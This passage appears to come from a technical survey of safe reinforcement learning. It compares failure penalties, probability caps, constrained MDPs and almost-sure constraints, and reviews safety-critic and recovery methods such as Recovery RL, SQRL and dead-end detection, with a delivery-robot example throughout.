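*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) argues that people find a cap on the probability of failure intuitive because it is a target failure rate, and that industries such as aviation and finance often state their requirements this way. A cap also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer of the delivery robot doubles every reward, the penalty needed to keep it off the short route rises from 132 to 264, but a 5% cap doesn't need to change.

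However, a cap gives the agent no reason to stay below the limit, so it will use up the whole allowance even for a tiny benefit. Suppose the delivery robot's long route took 7 steps instead of 20, which would make it worth 13, compared with 13.2 for the short route. Under a 5% cap, the best policy would still take the short route half the time. The robot would fall on 5% of its deliveries to gain an average of 0.1 per delivery, or 2 units of reward for each fall. Any penalty above 2 per fall would make the long route the better choice.

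A cap also means little unless we know how long an episode is and how many there will be. A robot that makes 20 deliveries a day with a 5% risk of falling on each has a 64% chance of falling at least once a day.

### The feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm learns two numbers for each state and action: the expected return $q(s,a)$ and the failure probability $f(s,a)$. It prefers the action with the highest value of

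$$\xi\, q(s,a) - f(s,a),$$

where the weight $\xi$ starts at zero. At first, then, only the risk counts, and the policy that the agent learns shows whether the cap is achievable at all. The algorithm then raises $\xi$ step by step until the failure probability exceeds the cap. If the algorithm discounts returns and risks equally, a weight of $\xi$ has the same effect as a failure penalty of $1/\xi$. The method is therefore a search for the right penalty, in which the designer only has to name the acceptable risk.

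The algorithm was first tested in a grid of 36 cells with failure states along two edges, where 21% of moves went in the wrong direction. One of the two goals was close to these edges. With the probability of failure capped at 13%, the policy that maximised return exceeded the cap from two cells. The policy with the lowest risk met the cap everywhere, but from some cells it headed for the more distant goal. The algorithm found a policy between the two.

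Their main experiment concerns a tank that feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 time steps, the agent chooses one of 21 outflow rates. The column works best at a rate of 0.8, so the reward is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75, but the inflow is random. Always choosing 0.8 would earn a perfect return, but an average inflow would bring the level to 0.74 after four steps, and a slightly larger one would overfill the tank.

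Geibel and Wysotzki compared their agent with an earlier method that calculates a schedule of outflows from a known model of the inflow. The agent's total squared deviation was 0.008 with a 20% cap and 0.020 with a 10% cap, compared with 0.012 and 0.048 for the earlier method. The agent had an advantage because it could see the tank's level and react to it. When it also had to fix its schedule in advance, it did slightly better than the earlier method with the 20% cap (0.010) and worse with the 10% cap (0.062). The stronger argument for learning is that it needs no model of the inflow and works with any distribution.

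The tank example also shows that capping the probability of failure differs from avoiding unpredictable returns, which many researchers call risk. A method designed to avoid unpredictable returns chose an outflow of 0.8 at every step, whatever its risk setting. That policy's return is always exactly zero, even when the tank overflows, so it has no variance and no bad worst case.

### Capping a cost and capping a probability

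Most research on safety limits uses a constrained MDP, which adds a cost $c_t$ to each step and limits the expected total. A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory ever violates safety. Both maximise expected return, and they differ in the condition:

$$\text{constrained MDP: } \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big] \le d \qquad\qquad \text{chance constraint: } \; F^\pi(s_0) \le \delta$$

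Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 22 representative works that limit an expected total cost and only four that use a chance constraint of this kind. An expected cost has the same mathematical form as an expected return, so existing algorithms can handle it with few changes.

The two conditions agree if failure is absorbing and incurs a cost of 1 only once, with no discounting. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the average cost equals the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this by adding a final absorbing state after every ending. The agent incurs the cost on the step from the failure state into this final state, which can happen only once.

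Limiting the probability of failure differs from limiting expected cost when violations can repeat. A policy that commits exactly one violation in every episode has an expected cost of 1 and a failure probability of 100%. A policy that commits a hundred violations in 1% of its episodes and none in the rest has the same expected cost but a failure probability of 1%. A cost limit does not distinguish between them. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider cost limits generally unsuitable for safety-critical applications because every trajectory may still contain a violation.

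A strict enough cost limit can still guarantee a chance constraint. An episode with a failure contains at least one violation, so the failure probability can't exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues describe earlier work that relies on this inequality. But the limit can be stricter than necessary. If a robot that enters a forbidden area typically stays there for 20 steps, each counted as a violation, a limit of 0.05 on expected violations allows it to enter in only 0.25% of episodes, rather than 5%.

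Another solution is to record in the state whether a violation has already happened and assign a cost only to the first. The expected cost then equals the failure probability even if the episode continues. But the cap gives the agent no reason to avoid a second violation, which is the source of the dispute over whether capped agents ignore safety after a failure. Geibel and Wysotzki accept this in the tank problem. They give failure states a value of zero because further violations would not count, so the controller could choose the ideal outflow from then on.

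### Late failures under discounting

Discounting weakens a cap even when failure is absorbing, because an agent can meet the cap by postponing failures instead of preventing them. The standard cost constraint in Wachi and colleagues' survey has a discount factor $\gamma_c$ strictly below 1. If $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 adds only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ to the expected cost, so a limit of 0.05 on that cost lets an agent fail at step 100 in almost 14% of episodes. A policy that is certain to fail at step 300 also satisfies the limit, because its expected cost is 0.049.

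Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a way to interpret the discounted cost as a probability. If the task has a $1-\gamma_c$ chance of ending at each step for some unrelated reason, the discounted cost is the probability that the agent fails before that happens. This makes sense for a machine that might be retired at any step and runs for 100 steps on average, but not for one that will certainly run for 300.

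They considered discounting risks because their algorithm may oscillate when it discounts only returns. They therefore learn with the discounted risk and use a second, undiscounted estimate to decide when $\xi$ has become too large. In the grid world, this led to the same policy as using the undiscounted risk throughout. If the longest possible episode has $T$ steps, a designer can also tighten the limit to $\gamma_c^T \delta$, which guarantees that the true failure probability is at most $\delta$. For a 5% cap and 300 steps, the limit is about 0.0025, which would be far too strict for failures near the start because they are barely discounted.

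### Why the best policy may be random

Without constraints, an agent never needs to randomise, because some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other. With a cap on the probability of failure, it may need to. If the delivery robot takes the short route with probability $x$ and otherwise the long one, its expected return is $13.2x$ and its failure probability is $0.1x$. A 5% cap allows $x$ to be at most 0.5, so the best policy takes the short route half of the time and has an expected return of 6.6. A robot that has to choose the same route every time must take the long one, for an expected return of 0.

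Randomising helps because each fixed route has a single level of risk, here 0% or 10%, and the cap lies between them. By choosing between the routes at random, the agent can reach any level of risk in between. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a theorem that limits how much randomising is needed. For a fixed starting state, one constraint and equal discount factors, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and between only two actions there.

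Geibel and Wysotzki nevertheless restrict their own algorithm to policies that don't randomise, partly because these are more predictable. There is also an ethical objection to randomising. On a day when the robot takes the short route, the risk of a fall is still 10%, so the coin toss doesn't protect a person standing on the stairs. The policy meets the cap at the start of the delivery but not at the top of the stairs. In Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation, the designer chooses the states where the cap must hold, and including the top of the stairs would rule out this policy. They chose only the starting state in the tank problem, and every non-failure state in the grid world.

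### Linear programming and Lagrange multipliers

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities and the problem is small, linear programming can find the best policy for a constrained MDP. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The expected return and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the objective and the constraint are linear. For the delivery robot, the program maximises $13.2x$ subject to $0.1x \le 0.05$ and $0 \le x \le 1$.

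Larger problems usually call for a Lagrangian method. It removes the constraint and instead subtracts from the return a multiple $\lambda$ of the amount by which the policy exceeds the cap. In the robot's case the agent maximises

$$13.2x - \lambda(0.1x - 0.05).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a failure penalty of $\lambda$, so the robot again switches routes at 132. At 132, every mixture of the routes gives 6.6, the value of the best capped policy. The designer can also use the multiplier to calculate the effect of loosening the cap. Raising the cap by one percentage point would add 1.32 to the value of each delivery.

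The algorithm finds $\lambda$ by trial and error. Chen and Paternain's version sets $S = 1$ after an episode without violations and $S = 0$ otherwise, and then updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(S - (1-\delta))\},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a 5% cap, a safe episode lowers $\lambda$ by $0.05\eta$ and an unsafe one raises it by $0.95\eta$. These changes balance out when exactly 5% of episodes are unsafe.

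But an acceptable average failure rate over many episodes does not make the final policy safe. A delivery robot that always picks the best route for the current $\lambda$ will take the short route until enough falls have pushed $\lambda$ above 132, then the long one until $\lambda$ drops below 132 again. It may fall on 5% of deliveries over all of training, but if training ends while $\lambda$ is below 132, the finished robot will take the short route and fall on 10%.

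### Policy gradients for a probability

Many algorithms improve a policy by using a policy gradient, which estimates the small change to the policy's parameters that would increase the return most. Chen and Paternain explain that researchers can also estimate a gradient for the probability that a whole trajectory is safe, and that this estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Each episode gives only one result, safe or unsafe, which the algorithm has to credit to every action in the episode. Methods that limit an expected cost reduce the noise by learning from each step separately, but they then solve the stricter problem in which every unsafe step counts.

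Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that rewards the agent for each run of $N+1$ consecutive safe steps. In an episode with steps $0$ to $T$, $N = 0$ rewards each safe step, and $N = T$ rewards only a fully safe episode. They prove that a policy's failure probability is at most $\delta$ if the expected number of safe runs is at least $T + 1 - N - \delta$.

This condition can be much stricter for intermediate values of $N$ than at either extreme. A single violation in the middle of a 101-step episode affects one step when $N = 0$, and the one run that covers the episode when $N = 100$. When $N = 50$, all 51 runs include the violation, so a 5% cap would allow such an episode only 0.1% of the time. Their algorithm avoids this problem by adjusting $\lambda$ according to how many whole episodes were safe. They report that it achieved a better trade-off between return and safety than either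 extreme in six simulated tasks, in which a ball or a car must move without leaving a safe area, speeding or hitting obstacles.

### Tree search with a learned failure estimate

An agent with a model of its environment can also look ahead before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, an algorithm that does this. At each step, RAlph builds a tree of possible futures. It can't follow them all to the end, so it uses learned estimates of the return and the failure probability where the branches stop. It then solves a linear program over this tree, which is much smaller than the full problem, and samples its next action from the probabilities in the solution.

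After each step, RAlph has to recalculate how much risk the agent is still allowed. In an example from the paper, the cap is 60% and the agent takes an action that leads to failure half of the time. If it survives, its later failure probability $r$ has to satisfy $0.5 + 0.5r \le 0.6$, so the cap for the rest of the episode is 20%. The cap can also rise, as it does from 5% to 10% when the delivery robot's coin toss sends it down the short route, because the other outcome of the toss carries no risk.

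Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, an earlier tree search that has no learned estimates. A robot had to collect gold in a maze with traps that might destroy it. In a small maze with 20 states, RAlph's average payoff was 40 with no risk allowed, 47 with a cap of 10% and 52 with a cap of 25%. RAMCP's averages were 13, 31 and 45. In a maze with 1,136 states and a cap of 10%, RAMCP failed in 65% of episodes and RAlph in 0.1%. RAMCP was too slow to find good plans in the time available, so the comparison shows the benefit of learned estimates rather than a flaw in the cap. RAlph also worked in a maze with 6.5 million states. It stayed within the cap in all of these tests, but this isn't guaranteed because it relies on learned estimates.

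ConstrainedZero, the algorithm by Moss and colleagues, replaces RAlph's table of estimates with a neural network and handles problems in which the agent can't observe the state directly. The network outputs the expected return, a promising action, and the failure probability. To train the failure estimate, the algorithm labels each step of a past episode by whether a failure occurred then or later. During the search, it combines the immediate failure probability $p$ with the network's estimate $p'$ for the future as $p + (1-p)p'$, optionally discounting the second term. The learned estimate works like a safety critic, but here it is used to enforce a cap.

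Enforcing the cap strictly during the search worked badly, because the estimates are imperfect and sometimes no action appears to meet the cap. ConstrainedZero therefore loosens the cap at a point in the tree whenever the latest estimate there exceeds it, and otherwise tightens it slightly, though never below the designer's target. It also ensures that at least one action is always permitted. Without this adjustment, the agent failed in 66% of episodes on a navigation task with a 1% cap, and in 69% on a carbon storage task with a 5% cap. With it, the failure rates were 1% and 5%. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the full algorithm had no failures.

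Moss and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical algorithm on the navigation task, using failure penalties between 10 and 1,000. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and failure rate than any of these settings, without requiring a search for the right penalty. This is the most direct evidence here for caps over penalties, but it comes from one task and 100 episodes per setting, too few to reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. The cap is also only a target, because the limit used in the search can rise above it.

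These algorithms must also handle caps that no policy can meet. When Geibel and Wysotzki added limits on the concentrations of two chemicals in the tank, the lowest risk their agent achieved was 6.2%, so it would not have met a 5% cap. In such cases, Brázdil and colleagues seek the highest payoff among the policies with the lowest possible risk.

### How much data a cap requires

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate failure probabilities from samples. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, work out how many samples this takes when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Their constraint is slightly more general than a cap on failure, because it limits to $\delta$ the probability that an episode's discounted total cost exceeds a budget $d$.

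The chance of going over budget depends on how much the agent has already spent, so Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state. The probability of going over then follows a step-by-step recursion, much like a value function. They round the budget down and the costs up, so rounding errors can only make the agent more careful. The algorithm then samples the outcomes of each action in each state, works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the samples, and assumes the worst of these at every step. It can use the same samples to check every candidate policy, including one it picks after looking at the data.

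Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples required for each pair of state and action is

$$\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H}{\rho^2}, \qquad \text{with } H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return, and $\rho$ is a safety margin. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The first term is what it usually takes to learn a good policy without any constraint, and the second is what it takes to be sure about safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a margin of one percentage point, the terms are 4 million and 1 million per state and action. The cap adds relatively little in this case, but cutting the margin to a tenth of a percentage point would raise the second term to 100 million.

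The result depends on strong assumptions. The learner can sample any action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a real machine. Each action can lead to only a limited number of next states, and the learner knows that number. The algorithm is compared only with policies whose probability of going over budget, under the rounded accounting, is below the cap by at least the margin $\rho$. Lu and Yi also assume that some planner can find the best policy once the samples have been collected. They show that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for all cases. Their result shows that a chance constraint need not require much more data than an ordinary problem, though it may require much more computation.

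They tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the total overload on the lines could exceed its budget with a probability of at most 15%. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials. The alternative method limited the expected overload strictly enough to guarantee the same 15%, and it found no acceptable policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With perfect knowledge of the grid, it would have earned only 0.2% less reward, so its main drawback was the amount of data it needed.

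Lu and Yi also give a policy-gradient method for randomised policies. Its guarantee is weaker because it may stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve but that is far from the best one. The method then tests this policy on new episodes and reports the problem as unresolved if the policy doesn't pass. With one constraint, a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, the test takes about 18,400 episodes.

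### Capping the chance of not succeeding

An agent can satisfy any cap on failure by standing still, if standing still is safe. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu et al., 2026) therefore studies a stronger requirement. The agent must have a probability of at least $p$ of reaching a target without entering a failure state on the way, and it must meet this requirement at the lowest expected cost. One of the paper's examples is a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting anyone while using as little battery power as possible.

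One approach starts from a function $v$ that equals 1 at the target, 0 in failure states, and $\gamma$ times the expected next value everywhere else. Success at step $T$ contributes $\gamma^T$ to $v$, so $v$ can never exceed the true probability of success. This error is on the safe side, whereas discounting a failure cost underestimates the risk of failure. But the bound becomes useless when the target is many steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always succeeds at step 100 gets a $v$ of 0.37, which is too low to show that it meets even a 50% success requirement.

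For their practical algorithm, RAPCPO, Pan and colleagues replaced $v$ with a function that also gives the agent feedback before it reaches the target, and they proved that this function still yields a lower bound on the probability of success. They then divided the bound by an estimate of the average $\gamma^T$ over successful episodes, to undo the effect of discounting. The result is more realistic but is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. They proved that the algorithm converges, under standard conditions, to a policy that is locally optimal for this substitute objective, but this doesn't establish that the policy meets the original requirement.

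In their experiments, the agent usually succeeded more often than required. With $p$ set to 50% and random noise added to the actions, a simulated one-legged robot reached the target in 94% of episodes and a two-legged runner in 80%. The algorithm favours changes that improve both cost and success, which they say typically pushes the success rate above $p$. When they varied $p$ for the one-legged robot, settings from 10% to 70% all gave high success rates at moderate cost, while settings of 80% and above raised the cost sharply for little extra success. So $p$ shifted the agent's priorities more than it set an exact probability of success, as a user might expect it to do.

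### Allowing no failures at all

The strictest cap is zero, and at that cap the various ways of writing a constraint are equivalent. If costs are never negative and their expected total is zero, the agent incurs a cost with probability zero, whether or not violations can repeat and whether or not later ones count for less. Researchers call a requirement that must hold with probability 1 an almost-sure constraint.

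*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which the agent must never take more than $\Delta$ units of damage in an episode. It shows that the agent has to remember how much damage it has already taken. In the paper's example, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best plan is to go left $\Delta$ times and then right. An agent that bases its choices only on its current position can't count how many times it has gone left, so its only policy that is certain to stay within the limit is to go right immediately.

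They then calculate the smallest damage budget $k^*(s,a)$ with which an action is safe:

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \left[\, \mathbf{1}(\text{damage possible on the way to } s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if damage can occur on that transition and 0 otherwise. The agent assumes the worst possible outcome of its current action and the best choice of action afterwards. With $\Delta = 0$, it may take only actions for which $k^*$ is zero.

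This formula depends only on whether each probability is zero, so a one-in-a-million chance of damage counts as much as an even chance. Almost-sure constraints can therefore be very conservative. The delivery robot has to take the long route, which is worth 0, compared with 6.6 under a 5% cap. If the long route also carried any chance of a fall, no way of delivering the parcel would be acceptable.

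How much a cap of zero lowers the average payoff depends on whether there is a safe alternative. In Brázdil and colleagues' smallest maze, it lowered the payoff by 24% compared with a 25% cap, but in their largest, by only 3% compared with a 10% cap. In another maze, a robot that sometimes slipped sideways could not step towards the gold without risking a slip into a trap. The only policy without risk was to walk in circles through four cells until a random slip pushed it into the right one. RAlph found this policy after some tuning.

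Castellano and colleagues say strictness helps because an agent that has identified the unsafe actions can discard them and look for a good policy among the rest. Brázdil and colleagues similarly say that RAlph explores much faster with a cap near zero, but the counts they report support this in only one of the three mazes where they also ran RAlph without a cap.

Pan and colleagues found that Sauté, a method for almost-sure constraints, was far too cautious when every step had a cost such as energy use, and in some cases rarely reached the target. But their test put Sauté at a disadvantage, because they set the cost limit to the average that their own algorithm had achieved, while Sauté is designed to stay within its limit in every episode.

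Even a cap of zero usually applies only to the finished policy. Castellano and colleagues point out that common methods for constrained problems typically guarantee safety only in the limit of infinite training, and may allow any number of violations before then.

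## The view that agents must turn back before failing

If a fall ends the episode, a robot that has fallen down the stairs has no useful choices left. A few steps earlier, it could still have stopped or stepped back. Advocates of pre-failure recovery therefore focus on those earlier steps. They also hope to prevent accidents during training, when many penalty and cap methods offer no protection.

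Suppose that every fall on the delivery robot's short route begins with a skid at step 2, and that a robot that carries on after a skid always falls at step 3. Turning back after a skid works 80% of the time, and the robot then needs 2 steps to return to the start and 20 for the long route. If the robot always tries to turn back, it falls on 2% of deliveries instead of 10%, and its plan is worth

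$$0.9 \times 15 + 0.08 \times (20 - 24) + 0.02 \times (-3) = 13.12$$

instead of 13.2. It avoids four falls out of five at a cost of 0.08 per delivery. But an agent that only maximises reward would not turn back, because after a skid it loses 1 by falling and 2 by going back and finishing the delivery. Many researchers therefore give the job of turning back to a separate part of the system, which ignores the task reward.

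### How a safety critic learns

Most of these systems use a safety critic to estimate the probability of future failure after each possible action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor for risk. In a failure state the estimate is 1. Everywhere else it is the average estimate one step later, multiplied by the discount factor.

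With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the estimate equals the probability of failure, because an episode that ends at its first failure can contain at most one failure. The factor $(1-c_t)$ stops the count there. If the critic also counted later violations, its estimates could exceed 1.

In practice, Thananjeyan and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0.5 and 0.85. A higher value lets the critic detect danger earlier, but if it is too high, the estimates rise almost everywhere and no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones. With values this low, the critics detect danger only shortly before failure. In one navigation task, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.65 and the agent had to turn back when the estimate exceeded 0.2. A collision certain to happen in three steps then has an estimate of $0.65^3 \approx 0.27$, but one certain to happen in four steps has an estimate of only 0.18, so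 the agent does not have to turn back. A warning three steps ahead would be far too late for the car that needs 50 steps to stop.

A critic also needs examples of failure to learn from. If $c_t$ is 0 at every step in the data, an estimate of zero everywhere satisfies the equation, and the critic predicts no danger anywhere. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to fail a few times. Designers can choose where those failures happen, and a comparison of failure counts depends heavily on whether it includes them.

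### Recovery RL

Recovery RL learns about failure from examples that a person collects before training starts. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. The examples do not have to show how to do the task, and most of the recorded steps are harmless. In a task where a robot gripper must lift one block without toppling the others, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation. These examples are used first to train the safety critic and the recovery policy, which is trained only to choose actions with a low estimated risk.

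A task policy then learns to maximise reward without considering safety. At every step it proposes an action $a^{\text{task}}$, and the system compares the critic's estimate for that action with a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the estimate is too high, the recovery policy's action $a^{\text{rec}}$ replaces the proposal:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

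The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that is safe enough. Both policies and the critic keep learning from the new experience.

When the recovery policy acts, the system stores the result under the action that the task policy had proposed. The task policy therefore learns as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall, the system records that the agent moved away from the wall and got no closer to the goal. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block-lifting task.

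All of this recovery happens before failure. A collision or a toppled block still ends the episode, so the recovery policy gets no training in what to do afterwards, such as standing up after a fall.

In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, four navigation and two block-lifting, and on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They compared it with five safe learning methods, including a plain failure penalty and several Lagrangian methods, and with an agent that ignored safety. In simulation, its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method. On the real robot, where they ran only two of the alternatives and trained each method three times, the ratio was 3 times as high.

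Most of the alternatives used the same critic and the same examples of failure, so the comparison mainly tests whether a separate recovery policy uses that information better than a single policy with two objectives. The plain penalty used neither, and Thananjeyan and colleagues included it because it worked surprisingly well. But the best penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000 across tasks, while Recovery RL's thresholds stayed between 0.05 and 0.35.

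On the block-lifting task, the agent performed much worse without the prepared examples, although 1,000 recorded steps worked nearly as well as 20,000. A recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model also did far better on this task than a network that picked the action with the lowest estimated risk.

### Practising where failures are tolerable

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) collect failures in a separate training phase. Their method, SQRL, first trains the agent on an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator or a robot that moves slowly. The agent then learns the real task while a critic trained in the first phase rates the risk of its proposed actions. SQRL has no recovery policy, so if the critic rates an action as too risky, the agent draws other actions from the same policy. If none is safe enough,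 it takes the least risky one. In a walking robot, such actions typically steadied the robot but reduced its reward for the rest of the episode.

The critic needs many examples of failure in the first phase, but these can make it overestimate risk. Early in training, an agent often follows a careful action with a reckless one, so a critic trained on all past experience will rate careful actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic mainly on recent episodes in which it was already filtering the actions. During this phase they also choose actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because these give the most information about where the boundary lies.

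They tested SQRL in simulation on three problems. In the first, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second had to walk at 0.4. In the third, a robotic hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice without dropping it. They compared SQRL with ordinary training and four safe learning methods, including one based on Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive algorithm.

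While learning the final task, the SQRL agent fell into the lava in only 1% of episodes. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as under ordinary training. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but a hand trained the ordinary way eventually turned it better. These rates exclude failures in the first phase, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot.

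Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the agent stays below the risk threshold throughout the second phase. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that the first phase covered every state and action the agent will meet later. It also assumes that from every non-failure state, some action can lead to another non-failure state. In an environment without randomness, this last assumption rules out dead ends.

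### Overestimating the danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues let the agent learn on the real task from the start, and make the critic overestimate risk to compensate for what it has not yet learned. They add a term to the critic's training objective that raises its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The critic therefore estimates a higher risk for an untried action than for a similar one the agent has tried.

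The limit on risk depends on how often the agent failed in the last batch of episodes. If $\chi$ is the acceptable failure rate and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in that batch, the agent looks for an action with an estimated risk of at most $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$. With $\chi = 0.03$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a recent failure rate of 1%, the limit is 0.0002. If more than 3% of recent episodes ended in failure, the limit is negative and no action can meet it, so the agent takes the least risky action it can find.

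They prove that, with high probability, the failure rate of each new policy during training is at most

$$\chi + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates risk, $\delta$ limits how far one update can change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk that the update causes in any state. Overestimating risk and making smaller updates both tighten the bound. But the second term can make the bound useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that term alone is greater than 1 unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007. A second theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designer lowers $\chi$ over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, a hundred times more practice leads to at most about ten times more failures.

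Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks. A point and a car had to avoid traps in a maze, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The walking robot started with a controller that could already stand, because walking was too hard to learn from scratch. They compared their method with ordinary training, training with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a well-known constrained algorithm, and a safety critic made of several networks whose disagreement signals uncertainty. They reported failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards.

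Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, have the agent abandon the attempt instead of steering away from danger. They train a classifier to distinguish steps that came before a failure from randomly chosen steps, so they don't need to identify steps that are certain to be safe. When the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the episode ends early. They also penalize the agent at every step in proportion to the predicted risk. In four simulated robot tasks, the method performed comparably to SMBPO, the method of Thomas and colleagues, without needing a model of the environment. But ending every risky episode early keeps the agent from practicing recovering from risky situations.

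### Telling dead ends from recoverable states

A safety critic's estimate of the probability of failure depends on which policy will act next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a critic should estimate this probability as if the recovery policy takes over after the next action, instead of as if the current policy continues. The paper compares the critic in Recovery RL to a learner driver who has left the road several times on narrow lanes and concludes that narrow lanes are too dangerous to drive on. The learner could safely practise there with an expert beside them who can take over at the last moment.

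This is the distinction between a dead end and a state that is merely dangerous for a beginner. Zhang and colleagues show that the best possible recovery policy separates the two cleanly if outcomes are not random and every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps. The discounted risk under that policy is then

$$V^*(s) \; \begin{cases} = 1 & \text{in a failure state} \\ \ge \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{H-1} & \text{in a dead end} \\ = 0 & \text{in every other state.}\end{cases}$$

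A threshold of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^H$ on the risk of each action keeps the agent out of dead ends and allows all other actions. The threshold becomes tiny when dead ends last many steps. For the car, with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.7$ and $H = 50$, it is about 0.00000002, which a learned critic could not reliably distinguish from zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on five simulated navigation tasks in which touching a hazard ended the episode. During training, their agent had 86 to 786 violations per task, compared with 92 to 1,006 for Recovery RL and 1,642 to 31,450 for an agent that ignored safety. It had fewer violations than Recovery RL in four of the five tasks. The difference in reward was larger. In a task where a point moves to a series of goals, their agent scored 14.1, while Recovery RL scored only 1.2 because its recovery policy kept interrupting the task.

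These counts leave out the failures in the 2 million recorded steps used to train the critic and recovery policy. Half of those steps came from training an agent that ignored safety, and the other half from random actions. The approach suits a designer who already has such records or can easily produce them in a simulator, but it doesn't let an agent learn safely from scratch.

Medical records let researchers study dead ends without running experiments. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues introduced the search for dead ends as a learning problem in 2019, and in 2021 Fatemi and colleagues applied it to patients with sepsis in intensive care. They wanted to identify treatments to avoid, rather than the best one to give. They trained one network to summarise a patient's condition and two others to discover and confirm dead ends. They also proposed a rule called treatment security, under which a policy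 avoids a treatment more often the more likely it is to lead to a dead end. If that chance is 80%, for example, the policy should avoid the treatment at least 80% of the time.

They found that dead ends occur in the clinical data, and that clinicians did not always give the treatments the rule would count as secure. Neither finding shows that different treatment would have saved a patient. Calling a state a dead end is a claim about every possible treatment, but the records contain only the treatments clinicians chose, for reasons the data may not include.

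### Ranking states by long-run survival

If every action carries some risk, an agent that keeps going for long enough will almost certainly fail. An undiscounted critic then gives every state a failure probability close to 1, so its values can't be used to rank states by safety. Discounting restores the differences between states but gives little weight to failures far in the future. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park et al., 2025) instead compares states by how likely the agent is to survive from each one for a long but finite time.

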